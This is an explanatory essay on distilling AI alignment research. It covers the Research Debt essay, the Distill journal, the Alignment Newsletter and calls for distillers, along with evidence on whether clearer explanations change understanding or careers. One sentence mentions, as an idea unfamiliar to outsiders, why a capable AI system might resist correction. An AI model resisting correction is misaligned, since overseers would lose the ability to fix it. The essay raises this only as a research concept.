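# Explaining AI alignment research: the demand for distillation and the evidence on its effects

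## What distillation is and how its effects can be measured

In AI safety, distillation means reworking existing research so that it is easier to understand. The result may be a two-paragraph summary of a technical paper, a course, a book, or a film for people who don't read papers. Since 2017, several people in the field have argued that it has too little distillation, and organisations have funded more. This doesn't show whether the explanations changed what anyone understood, believed or did, which is harder to determine.

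AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, and the term also refers to research on that problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. According to the report, these humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice matters because a system that faithfully helps a fraudster is aligned with its user but with almost no one else.

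AI safety is the field that works to prevent serious harm from AI, and most people treat alignment as one part of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to placing alignment inside safety. It argues that a system can meet a well-intentioned specification and still do harm, so developers who equate safety with meeting the specification have skipped the safety work.

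Much of the writing for outsiders is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause this. That disagreement matters when judging an explainer (a text, video or course for people who do not work on the subject), because the audience may have good reasons to remain unconvinced.

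The word "distillation" has several meanings. Machine-learning engineers use it for an unrelated training method, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Within alignment, some people mean only a clearer restatement of one existing work, while others include any intuitive account that draws on many sources, which is harder to distinguish from original research. *the benefits of distillation in research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives general relativity as an example. Analogies for curved spacetime now let a thirteen-year-old follow the intuitive parts of a theory that was far harder to understand when Einstein proposed it. The post also describes clarifying confused concepts as closer to research than to summary.

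### Three audiences

Alignment researchers already know the vocabulary, but they are short of time. When a paper is badly written, each reader has to work out what the author could have explained once. Chris Olah and Shan Carter call the resulting gap in a field's understanding "research debt". A good summary saves each reader time because it takes minutes to read, while the paper takes hours. However, readers who skip the paper will pick up any errors in the summary.

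Other machine-learning researchers have the mathematics and programming skills, and many could work on alignment if they wanted to. But they are often unfamiliar with its ideas, such as why someone might expect a capable system to resist correction. A shorter version of a specialist paper helps them little if it assumes the same background. They need the premises spelled out, preferably in the terms of their own field, and they are well equipped to find flaws in the reasoning.

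Videos and articles for the public have to compete for attention with everything else on the screen, and hardly anyone in this audience has a professional reason to finish them. A creator may therefore leave out detail to keep people watching, which is reasonable in a film but would be a poor choice in a research summary.

Explainers for machine-learning researchers and the public are often part of field-building, which is work meant to increase the number or skill of people in AI safety. A summary for specialists succeeds if they understand the paper, but an explainer funded to recruit people must also bring some of its readers into the field.

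### From exposure to result

The social psychologist William McGuire divided the processing of a persuasive message into twelve steps, from exposure, attention and interest through comprehension and acceptance to memory, decision and behaviour. On the account in the Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*, nobody reaches a step without having passed all the earlier ones, so a campaign that everybody notices will still fail if nobody can follow it. For explainers of alignment, six links are enough:

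- exposure: a person sees the explainer;
- understanding: the person can say what the argument is;
- belief: the person thinks the argument is right, or gives it more weight than before;
- intention: the person plans to do something about it;
- action: the person does it, by changing jobs, say, or starting a research project;
- result: the action improves research or lowers a risk.

Measuring one link does not measure the next. Losses also multiply across the links, so if half of the people at each link went on to the next, about 3 in 100 of those exposed would reach the end.

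The closest research on whether people act on their intentions comes from psychology, and mainly concerns health. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites meta-analyses in which roughly half of the people who intended to adopt a healthy behaviour did not follow through. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that intention and behaviour correlate at about 0.40 to 0.48 in studies that only measure them. In experiments that change people's intentions and then observe what they do, the corresponding figure is between 0.08 and 0.18. People who intend to act are likelier to do so, but changing someone's intentions affects their behaviour much less than the correlation suggests. These numbers may not carry over to careers in AI safety, but a career is a harder commitment than an exercise plan, so it would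 be surprising if the gap were smaller.

The benefit of someone taking a job in AI safety depends on how good their work is and whether they displace another applicant who would have done just as well.

### Explaining and persuading

An explanation succeeds if the reader understands the argument, even if they reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines persuasion as using communication to change someone's beliefs, whether by rational argument, emotional appeal or appeal to authority, so an attempt at persuasion fails if the reader understands the argument but rejects it. Many explainers try to do both at once, and a single question about whether the audience now agrees can't distinguish understanding from persuasion.

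An old experiment shows how much retaining a message can differ from accepting it. In *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, Greenwald (1968) notes that people judge a lecture by what the students retain and a persuasive message by what the audience accepts, and that most theorists had assumed retention led to acceptance. To test this, he gave groups of students arguments about American foreign aid. Some received six arguments in favour, some six against, and three further groups received all twelve. Of these three, one rehearsed only the favourable arguments, one only the unfavourable, and one all twelve.

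The people who saw only one side moved towards it. Those who saw both sides but rehearsed one remembered an average of 3.0 of their assigned arguments and only 0.3 of the others, so their memories were nearly as one-sided as those of the first groups. Yet their opinions did not differ according to which side they had rehearsed, immediately or a week later. Knowing that credible opposing arguments existed seems to have been enough to stop them moving towards the side they rehearsed, even when they could hardly recall those arguments. The groups had fewer than twenty members each, too few to rule out a modest difference, but Greenwald concluded that learning the content of a message is not sufficient for persuasion and perhaps not even necessary.

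Taking in the arguments is "perhaps not even necessary" for changing one's mind, which is a problem for McGuire's strict sequence. If people can change their minds because they trust the speaker or because the film frightened them, a shift in opinion is not evidence that they understood the arguments. The six links are more useful as a list of things to measure separately than as a law about how people change their minds.

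Greenwald thought that what people tell themselves in response to a message mattered more than the message itself. In a second experiment, about 180 students each made up five arguments for either career-oriented or liberal-arts education, then studied five that another student had written for the opposite side. They remembered far more of their own arguments, and on average their opinions followed the side they had been randomly assigned to argue for. If Greenwald was right, a viewer who spends a film thinking of objections may come out more opposed than before.

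### Four kinds of evidence

Audience counts are the easiest evidence to collect, because platforms record views and minutes automatically, but they measure only exposure. Krugman (1965) recalled that in the years after the First World War people had assumed that exposure to the mass media equalled persuasion, and that researchers had since come to think the media's powers were limited. Some evaluators now weight each minute by the quality of the audience and the message, which adds the evaluator's judgement to the count but does not measure what viewers learned.

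Retrospective attribution means asking people afterwards what led them to a belief or a career. It is useful because it starts from the outcome that funders care about, but it can't show what people would have done without the material they credit. Someone who read a book, watched a lecture series and had a friend in the field may sincerely credit all three, but might still have entered the field without any one of them. Surveys of people who entered the field also leave out those who saw the same material and were bored or put off by it.

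A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same questions before and after exposure, with no comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes one from a science book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The researchers asked the audience about the size of the risk, their confidence, and the priority of reducing it, and examined whether the shifts depended on prior familiarity with the subject. They also compared the answers with a survey of AI researchers and polls of students and the public. These comparisons show how the audience differs from other groups, but not how the same people would have answered if they hadn't attended the talk.

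One recurring difficulty with this design is self-selection. People choose whether to attend a talk, watch a video to the end or fill in the second questionnaire, so those whom researchers measure differ from those they do not. People who attend a talk on AI risk may be unusually ready to take the risk seriously, so their change of mind is a poor guide to how a randomly chosen person would react.

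The other is the pressure to give the answer the researcher seems to want. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* traces the idea to the psychologist Martin Orne, who noticed that people in experiments guessed the purpose of the study and tried to help by being a "good subject". People who answer a second questionnaire about extinction after hearing a talk on it can easily guess the questionnaire's purpose.

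It is unclear how much people change their survey answers to fit what they think the researchers expect. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what the researchers expected to find. In the first experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57% later named that as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. But those told gave 35 cents on average and the others gave 32, a difference that chance could easily explain. The third experiment is the most like a test of an explainer, because it tried to change attitudes towards social groups. There, telling people the expected result moved their answers by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. A meta-analysis that Woodley and colleagues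 cite did find a small effect, mostly among students tested in person. A book talk is closer to that setting than a web survey is, so the effect is a bigger concern there.

A randomised experiment avoids self-selection by assigning people by chance to see the explainer or something else. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from what they saw. Of the four, this is the best evidence about cause, but it usually leaves out ordinary viewing conditions and lasting effects. Participants paid to watch a video don't have ordinary viewers' reasons to click away. Researchers also tend to question them straight afterwards, before the effect has had time to fade. In the foreign-aid experiment, the people who rehearsed one side had lost two-fifths of their assigned arguments within a week.

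### An invented example

In an invented example, a video costs $100,000 to make and 100,000 people watch it. Some years later, 50 of them work in AI safety and credit the video, but 40 of those would have entered the field anyway through a friend, a course or another video.

Dividing the cost by the number of people who credit the video gives $2,000 per entrant. But the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the explainer, is only 10 entrants, at $10,000 each. The other 40 would have entered anyway, though they credited the video honestly and accurately, and it may well have been what first interested them.

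The correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a course costs the same $100,000 and 20 entrants credit it, but 5 of them would have come anyway. The course costs $5,000 per credited entrant, two and a half times as much as the video. But it costs about $6,700 for each of the 15 entrants it actually added, which is less than the video costs per added entrant.

The cost estimate depends on the assumption that 40 of the entrants would have joined the field without the video, a number that audience counts and career surveys don't measure. If the true figure were 45, the cost per additional entrant would double to $20,000; if it were 30, the cost would halve to $5,000. Surveys may also miss people who entered because of the video but forgot seeing it. Someone who would otherwise have entered three years later is neither an additional entrant nor a person on whom the video had no effect.

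A randomised experiment could in principle settle the matter, but too few people enter the field. If the 50 are the only viewers who enter it, the video raises the rate of entry from 40 to 50 in 100,000. A researcher would need roughly 700,000 people in each group, followed for years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It is far more practical to test whether a few hundred people understand an argument better or worry more after reading it, and then estimate how many will ever act.

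## The 2017 essay "Research Debt" and the journal Distill

The case for distillation in alignment draws on *Research Debt* (2017), an essay about research in general by Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked at the AI research group Google Brain. In March 2017 they launched *Distill*, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. They announced it with OpenAI, DeepMind and others as partners (Carter and Olah, 2017), and the journal published *Research Debt* two days later.

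Olah and Carter compare learning a field to climbing a mountain. Researchers who reach the top add stones to it, so each newcomer has further to climb, and people come to treat the climb as a rite of passage. Olah and Carter think that good textbooks, reviews and tutorials could make it far easier. They borrow the word "debt" from programmers, who run up "technical debt" when they write software in a quick way that causes trouble later. Their essay gives four forms of research debt, which the Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page quotes in full:

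- poor exposition: nobody has explained an important idea well, so every reader has to struggle with it;
- undigested ideas: the idea is still rough, and nobody has found the analogies and language that would make it easy;
- bad abstractions and notation: a field is stuck with the first formalism someone developed, as when physicists call an object with extra electrons negative;
- noise: countless papers compete for attention, and researchers have no easy way to filter or summarise them.

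Better writing fixes only one kind of research debt, poor exposition. Digesting an idea or replacing a notation means changing the idea itself, which Olah and Carter say can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They conclude that a field can't hand this work to less skilled non-experts or leave it to one person writing a textbook. They also think experts experience research debt mainly as noise. A distillation reduces that noise if people read it instead of the papers, but otherwise it gives them more to read.

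### The multiplier

The essay's central argument is about interpretive labour, the work a reader must do to understand what an author has written. Every reader repeats that work, so small savings add up. Olah and Carter give the example of Olah's blog, where the average post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about 30 hours in total.

Suppose a paper takes each reader three hours, and another 20 hours of writing would cut that to two. With 200 readers, the author's 20 hours save 200 hours of reading. With 20 readers, the time saved equals the time spent, and with 10 it is only half the time spent. The extra writing saves time overall when the number of readers multiplied by the time each one saves exceeds the time the author spends on it.

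Many papers probably fall below that threshold. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), the note suspending the journal, the editors wrote that thousands of papers have an audience of only "a handful of the same researchers we ask to perform review". The total time saved can also be misleading when each reader saves only a second or so, because that is too little time to use for research.

The calculation also leaves out what readers do with the result. If 190 of the 200 readers never use it, a clearer paper saves each of them an hour, but a reliable one-line summary would save each of them nearly three by letting them skip the paper. A clearer paper may also attract people who would never have opened the original. If 100 of them spend two hours each on it, they use up all 200 hours that the others saved, and the clearer version is worth writing only if some of the newcomers use the result. Most readers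 of explainers aimed at outsiders would otherwise have spent no time on the subject, so these explainers save little time and have to be judged by what their readers do with them.

Olah and Carter also apply the argument to a group whose members all read each other's work. If each person spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding each colleague's, the total per person in a group of *N* is roughly *a* + *bN* hours. With the numbers above and an original writing time of 20 hours, someone with 300 hours a year for reading and writing could follow 93 colleagues. If everyone wrote for 40 hours and this cut the reading time to two hours per paper, that person could follow 130. In a group of ten, though, the same change would raise each member's total from 47 hours to 58.

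When following everyone becomes too much work, researchers specialise, and Olah and Carter think the field then fragments. Their model assumes that people need to follow everyone else's work. This is more true of a small new field than of a large one, where specialising may do little harm. In the model, the problem persists because an author who spends the extra 20 hours recovers none of that time unless colleagues do the same.

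### Why researchers neglect distillation

Olah and Carter say many researchers want to explain ideas but can't, because their colleagues don't regard it as a real research contribution. A would-be distiller therefore has no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models. Olah and Carter accept that some researchers may want their work to look difficult, especially if it isn't very interesting or they don't want competitors to catch up. They doubt that this is the main reason research is poorly explained, because most good researchers they know don't seem to care much about such things.

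Lucy Keer's blog post *Research debt, double distilled* (2017) describes this from experience. Keer finished a physics thesis believing that she loved physics but was bad at research, and she left academia because it had no place for the work she wanted to do. She thought people like her "tend to disappear quickly" where only research is rewarded. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth appealed to potential distillers in his field.

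Olah and Carter base all this on personal experience, and they acknowledge that they may not be cynical enough. *ShortScience.org* (2017), which introduces a website where researchers post summaries of papers, is more cynical. It offers no data either, but its reasons why papers are hard to read include jargon that makes ordinary ideas sound new and obscure passages that keep readers from finding flaws.

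An experiment in economics found that reviewers preferred papers edited for clarity, which is evidence against the idea that obscurity impresses them. For *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had professional editors rework 30 papers by economics PhD students, mostly in the title, abstract and introduction, at about six hours per paper. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones. None of them saw both versions of the same paper or knew that any had been edited. They rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations better and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference.

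Feld and colleagues found only one earlier experiment of this kind, and it had the opposite result. In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts rated the clearer versions lower. The newer study deserves more weight because it is larger and better designed, though two of its three authors worked for the firm that did the editing. Most of the students were not native English speakers, so their writing had plenty of room for improvement, and the economists typically spent under five minutes on each paper.

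So making a paper look difficult probably doesn't help an economist get it accepted, which supports Olah and Carter's doubts about that motive. But these rewards go to authors who clarify their own papers. Someone who spends a month explaining other people's results has no new result to submit, and Distill tried to fill this gap.

### What Distill published

Distill's editors wanted explanations, visualisations and interactive articles to count as scientific publications. The journal's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* says that researchers get no credit for such work unless they also write a conventional "proxy" paper about it, which means doing the work twice. The editors reasoned that if a peer-reviewed journal published the work directly, universities and employers would reward it as they reward other papers.

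The articles ran in a web browser, and many had diagrams that readers could manipulate. One by Gabriel Goh explained momentum, a training method that carries part of each adjustment to a model into the next. According to *Distill Update 2018*, a review by the editors, Goh saw where his own thinking was incomplete when he turned his mental picture into a working diagram. One author's experience is limited evidence, but it supports the essay's claim that explaining an idea and understanding it go together. Reviewers used the issue tracker on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so readers could follow the discussion and propose corrections after publication.

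By August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers and attracted over a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which the editors said would put Distill in the top 2% of journals, though they conceded that the comparison favors a journal with so few papers. Some articles linked to notebooks, pages where readers could run and change the code, and about 3% of those articles' readers opened one. This may be the most informative figure, because opening a notebook is closer to using a result than reading an article is, but none of the figures measures what readers learned.

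Distill also published new research in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In 2018 it published "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", by Olah, Carter and five others (ML Anthology, *Distill 2018*). In 2020 Olah and his colleagues began the Circuits articles, which traced how neurons in an image-recognition network combine simple features, such as wheels and windows, into detectors for larger objects, such as cars. These articles presented new findings with unusually careful explanations, so their influence is evidence that good exposition helps original papers, but only weak evidence that distilling older papers helps.

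Distill also planned to reward explainers directly, with annual prizes of $10,000 from a $125,000 endowment given by Olah, the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Google's Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, Open Philanthropy lists its $25,000 share under potential risks from advanced AI. It hoped the prize would encourage researchers to understand fully how machine-learning systems work. The prize drew 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long that the organisers had no good way of judging. By August 2018 they had not awarded it, and they do not seem to have announced a winner since.

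### Why it stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which is now listed as indefinite on the journal's website. *Distill Hiatus* attributes the break partly to burnout. The editors were volunteers with research jobs, and they often spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams and writing in an early article, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. In 2018 they had reported that editing an article could take 20 to 80 hours, and they changed the review process to reduce the load.

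The work also gave the editors conflicting roles. An editor who had coached an author for weeks still had to decide whether to reject the article. Few people had the skills, so the editors wrote many of the articles themselves, which critics called a kind of corruption. For that reason, the editors held back some of their own articles, although they thought readers would have valued them.

They had also stopped believing the theory behind the journal. They wrote that more liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while more conservative ones were not persuaded by publication in Distill. They now thought the main obstacles were the effort such articles take and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they need.

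This partly weakens the essay's explanation, and Olah helped to write both documents. If effort and rare skills are the main obstacle, recognition alone won't produce many more distillations. But Distill never tested the effect of giving researchers full credit for distilling, because the conservative institutions didn't give it. It also didn't pay anyone a salary to do the work.

The sums involved were small compared with the benefits the essay's arithmetic implies. A million readers over 12 papers is about 83,000 per paper. If each of those readers saves a little over two seconds, together they save as much time as 50 hours of editing takes, not counting the author's own time. Editing all 12 papers at that rate would take 600 hours, roughly a third of one person's working year. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $60,000, less than half of the prize endowment.

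A prize is a poor way to fund that work, because it pays only the winners, and only after they finish. One $10,000 award spread across 59 submissions averages about $170 each. Paying editors and authors for their time would have addressed the burnout more directly, but it wouldn't have created more people with the right skills, at least not quickly, and paid editors would still have had to reject authors they had coached. The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, which removes the conflict over rejection but leaves authors to find their own help and money.

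### Evidence that clearer writing helps

The most direct evidence on comprehension comes from an experiment that Freeling and colleagues published in 2021. According to Feld and colleagues' summary, undergraduates read either original or improved versions of abstracts from health science, physics and politics. Those who read the improved versions understood them better, found them more readable and felt more confident in their understanding. Specialists may gain less, since they can fill in what a badly written abstract leaves out.

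Studies disagree on whether clearer papers get more citations, which should show whether researchers go on to use them. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, compared the most and least cited tenths of papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstracts of the most cited papers scored 2.1 points higher on Flesch Reading Ease, a small difference on a scale that runs from 0 (hardest) to 100 (easiest) and is based on the length of words and sentences. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) cites a study of 3,229 *Economics Letters* articles in which the more readable abstracts also had more citations.

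Most of the studies reviewed in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) found the opposite. In the largest, which covered 4.3 million articles, those with more complex abstracts had more citations. In a smaller study, articles with more readable abstracts had slightly fewer citations in biology and biochemistry (a correlation of 0.07). Readability made no significant difference in chemistry or the social sciences.

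None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the writing. An important result may need technical language and attract citations for reasons unrelated to how it is written. *Impact of lexical and sentiment factors on the popularity of scientific papers* (2016), the study of 4.3 million articles, found that the number of authors and the length of the abstract were among the strongest predictors of citations. Any effect of readability on citations seems to be small, and its direction may differ between fields.

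Thompson and Hanley's *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), a randomised trial, gives better evidence on reuse. PhD students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. The researchers posted a random half in January 2015 and held back the rest. They then compared the wording of both sets with that of journal papers published before and after that date. The wording of later papers shifted towards the posted articles, relative to those held back, by the equivalent of about one meaningful word in 830.

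Thompson and Hanley found this shift in introductions, results and conclusions, but no significant shift in methods sections. Chemists may have used the articles to describe their work and relate it to other research, without changing their experiments. But the researchers looked only three to nine months ahead, probably too soon for new experiments to be published. Papers cited in the posted articles had about 21% more citations than those cited in the held-back articles, but the difference could be due to chance.

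The students received $100 per article, and Thompson and Hanley roughly calculated that Wikipedia was about 2,000 times as cost-effective as conventional ways of spreading results. Their calculation treats every changed word as equally valuable, so it is a poor measure of the benefit to science. The trial compared having an accessible explanation on Wikipedia with not having one, which is closer to distillation than to polishing a paper's prose.

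A second round, with 45 articles on econometrics, drew too few readers for the experiment to detect an effect. The chemistry pages had more than thirty times as many views. The econometrics articles took about as much effort to write, but far fewer people could benefit from them.

### Measuring research debt itself

Nobody seems to have measured research debt directly. In machine learning, Rangarajan and Krishnan came closest by analysing 24,772 NeurIPS papers. The average Flesch score of the abstracts fell from about 24 to 13 between 1987 and 2024, and a score near 10 means the text requires doctoral-level reading skills. Acronyms in titles rose from 0.33 to 3.21 per 100 words. About 89% of the acronyms appeared fewer than ten times in the collection, compared with 79% across science, so most readers who learn one will rarely need it again.

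These figures relate to poor exposition, and the conference's growth from under 100 accepted papers a year to about 4,500 relates to noise. But a readability formula doesn't measure whether an idea is undigested or its notation badly chosen, and a short sentence can be harder to understand than a long one. The scores are open to dispute even as measures of readability. Six language models gave the same abstracts roughly constant readability ratings until 2022 and higher ones since. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that the models give high ratings to fluent prose without accounting for the effort it demands of human readers.

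Debt is easier to study in software than in papers, because programmers often admit to shortcuts in code comments, while researchers seldom mark the passages they know to be unclear. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) draws on 28,680 such comments from nine projects and identifies "scientific debt", meaning weak scientific assumptions and inaccuracies in the code that could make results invalid. This is a different problem from a badly explained idea.

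A direct measure would compare how long people take to understand a result from the original paper and from a good explanation. Researchers could randomly assign readers to one or the other, time them, and ask both groups the same questions. A few dozen readers would be enough for a single paper if the difference were large, but someone would have to write the explanation first.

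## Summaries for alignment researchers: the Alignment Newsletter and the 2022 call for distillers

Between 2018 and 2022, many alignment researchers kept up with their field through the Alignment Newsletter, a roughly weekly email of summaries. Rohin Shah started it as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, after someone at a seminar proposed that the researchers take turns finding new papers for each other. Shah already summarised papers for his own notes, so he volunteered to do it alone. He tried the emails out on his colleagues for almost two months before making them public in April 2018.

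Issues of the Alignment Newsletter opened with highlights and sorted the remaining papers and posts by topic. One issue led with a summary of David Roodman's analysis of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. Each entry had a summary, credited to its writer, and often an opinion on the work. Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet, which Shah used a couple of times a week to find papers he half remembered.

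In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah wrote that the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. Authors tend to believe their own ideas are important, and many write partly to impress, so a researcher who wasn't involved can help readers judge how much the work matters. But Shah had decided at the start to avoid strong criticism of any particular piece of research. He expressed his sharper disagreements elsewhere, so readers couldn't treat a mild opinion as an endorsement.

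### What it cost and who read it

By 2019 each issue took 15 to 20 hours, including two to five from Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who had joined as writers. Shah would have read some of the papers anyway, but he estimated that the newsletter's first year took 300 to 400 hours he would otherwise have spent on something else, about as much as two of his research projects combined.

About 450 people opened each issue, so by the multiplier argument, 20 hours of work was worthwhile if each of them saved a little under three minutes. But most of them probably wouldn't have spent time on the papers otherwise. The newsletter had 889 subscribers after a year, and Shah estimated that only 100 to 200 of them would be safety researchers, even if most safety researchers had signed up. If 100 researchers opened each issue, each had to save 12 minutes. Skipping one irrelevant paper would save that much,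 so the time spent on the newsletter seems reasonable as long as researchers did use the summaries to decide what to read.

To find out who the others were, Shah looked up 25 random subscribers. Four belonged to the existential risk community, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no publicly visible interest in the subject, and five he couldn't easily trace. The rest were students, people at AI start-ups and people with a general interest. He was surprised that so many other people found the newsletter worth receiving, because he wrote it for technical safety researchers and didn't explain their jargon.

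Shah had little idea what readers got from the newsletter. Apart from one colleague, they commented on the content about once every three or four weeks. He wondered whether he was telling people things they hadn't known but agreed with as soon as they read them, and he suspected that people don't learn much that way. The benefit to his reputation would not have justified the time, but he concluded that the newsletter was probably worth the effort because people in the field kept thanking him. Still, he saw a real chance that he would change his mind if he knew what they valued.

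The lack of response is weak evidence against the newsletter. One reader explained that most subscribers got it by email and would never see a comment posted on a forum, and that few of those who did would care about the particular paper. The same reader said that without the newsletter they would not know how to find all the relevant new work. Readers of research rarely comment in any case. Oderinwale (2025) points out in *Distilling Research at Scale* that most papers on alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints, have no comments.

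Shah also considered whether the newsletter could do harm. If nearly everyone in a small field reads the same source, they may all adopt a belief from it and then grow more confident because everyone else seems to share it. He wasn't very worried, because the "big" idea he had repeated most often was his disagreement with how Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, think about the problem, and their view was still common among researchers. This is reassuring about herd behaviour, but it also suggests that a year of summaries and opinions had changed researchers' basic beliefs very little. Nobody measured those beliefs before and after.

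### The newsletter after three years

In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), Shah reported 2,443 subscribers, of whom 39% (about 950 people) typically opened an issue, twice as many people as in 2019. But the share who clicked through to a source had fallen from 10–15% to 4%, or roughly 100 people in both years.

One reason may be that the summaries had changed. Shah distinguished "advertisements" from "explanations". Advertisements give a paper's problem and results so that readers can decide whether to read it, while explanations also give the key insights so that they don't have to. He had moved towards explanations and sometimes gave a whole issue to one topic. Someone who understands a result from the newsletter doesn't need to click, so a low click rate may be a sign of success. It may equally mean that people opened the email and skimmed it. Asking a few dozen subscribers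 to explain a result from the latest issue would have helped to tell which.

In 2019 Shah had worried that there was too much research to cover. Two years later he was covering fewer items per issue and choosing them partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He warned readers that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field and that they shouldn't treat it as an evaluation of anyone's work. He said other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set of papers.

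For a time, additional writers kept the newsletter's coverage broad. In the summer of 2019 Shah could manage only one issue every two weeks, so he advertised for contributors. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced a team of eight active summarisers, a formal application process and the option of being paid. The newsletter became weekly again, and Shah found the recruits easier to train than he had expected. But by 2021 more than half of the nine contributors had stopped writing summaries, and the others wrote only occasionally. Shah could have recruited replacements but chose to continue with a newsletter that mostly presented his own views.

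Shah's experience complicates the claim that the field was short of distillers. He could find and train people to write good summaries, but they didn't stay. He also saw limited demand for more summaries, at least of the kind he was writing. When a reader suggested in 2019 that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, Shah replied that the newsletter would double in length and that people already didn't read all of it. He thought a full-time researcher like him would do more good by researching than by summarising everything.

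Both retrospectives asked readers to fill in a survey. In 2021 Shah wrote that two years earlier he had been "pretty uncertain" about the newsletter's impact, and that this hadn't changed. The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers by March 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. That July, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022) was subtitled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", and the last audio edition listed in the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is number 173, from 21 July 2022.

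### Wentworth's call

Shah's newsletter helped people who had too much to read. In *Call For Distillers* (April 2022), John Wentworth wrote that much of the research was too hard to understand even for readers who had the time. He said that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at explaining their ideas intelligibly, and that a good explanation takes a lot of work even for those who write well.

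Wentworth gave as an example one of his own results on abstraction, the way people can describe a complicated system by a few of its features. He had defined an abstraction as information that many parts of a system carry redundantly, and he argued that this is equivalent to the information that remains relevant in distant parts of the system. A room's temperature is an example, because a thermometer in any corner gives roughly the same reading. Explaining the result took so long that he published the post about two months after working out the rough mathematics. Even then he didn't think the explanation was very good, and he still hadn't written a post on why the result was interesting.

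This is only one case, and the two months are elapsed time, which may be far more than the hours Wentworth worked. But the multiplier argument leaves out the delay. Nobody else could read, use or correct the result while he was working on the explanation.

Wentworth proposed two jobs, independent distiller and adjunct distiller. An independent distiller would take published work, explain its purpose and the intuition behind its argument, and find new examples. Wentworth gave Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, as an example, but wanted distillers to write something more technical. An adjunct distiller would work with one researcher or a small team and regularly write up their thinking. This would save the researchers time, and the examples might speed up their research. Mark Xu had done this with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

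Wentworth expected skill to be the main constraint on independent distillers, while for adjuncts it would be finding a researcher or team to work with. Either kind of distiller has to be able to:

- think of intuitive examples while reading or discussing mathematics;
- extract the central intuitive story from a mathematical argument;
- convey technical intuitions to a wider audience in words and drawings;
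- do most of the work of closing the gap in understanding, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to.

An adjunct also needs to write decent accounts quickly and often, without being too perfectionist. Few people meet all these requirements. Someone who can find the idea behind new mathematics may well be able to do research, and Wentworth believed Xu had taken the work with research in mind. He expected this path to be common, but he thought people who specialised in distillation would become better at it.

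Wentworth advised would-be independent distillers to choose some research, explain it, and use the results as samples in a grant application, noting that the first few might not be very good. Becoming an adjunct is harder because it requires a willing researcher. He suggested just asking one, or first interviewing a researcher about some part of their work and writing that up.

Some replies showed demand for distillation. One person was looking for distillers and offered to pay. Others pointed to a job advertised by researchers working on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about a world too complex for it to model fully. A reader who thought the theory might be important had tried to read the original posts and given up.

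Wentworth himself would not pay for distillations of his own work. He didn't want the administrative burden, and he said their audience was "everyone except me", so other people were well placed to set up rewards. That is reasonable from his point of view, but each of those people would gain only a little from any one explanation. Unless a funder or an employer pays on behalf of all of them, a distillation can go unfunded even when its total value far exceeds its cost.

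### Objections to the call

Several readers doubted that distillation is a separate activity from research. One pointed out that researchers also read, get confused and resolve their confusion, and differ from distillers mainly in not writing down how they did it. Someone trying to explain a paper may also discover that it is wrong, which is original research. This reader had recently spent months writing explanations and suspected that others would learn less from reading them than he or she had from writing them.

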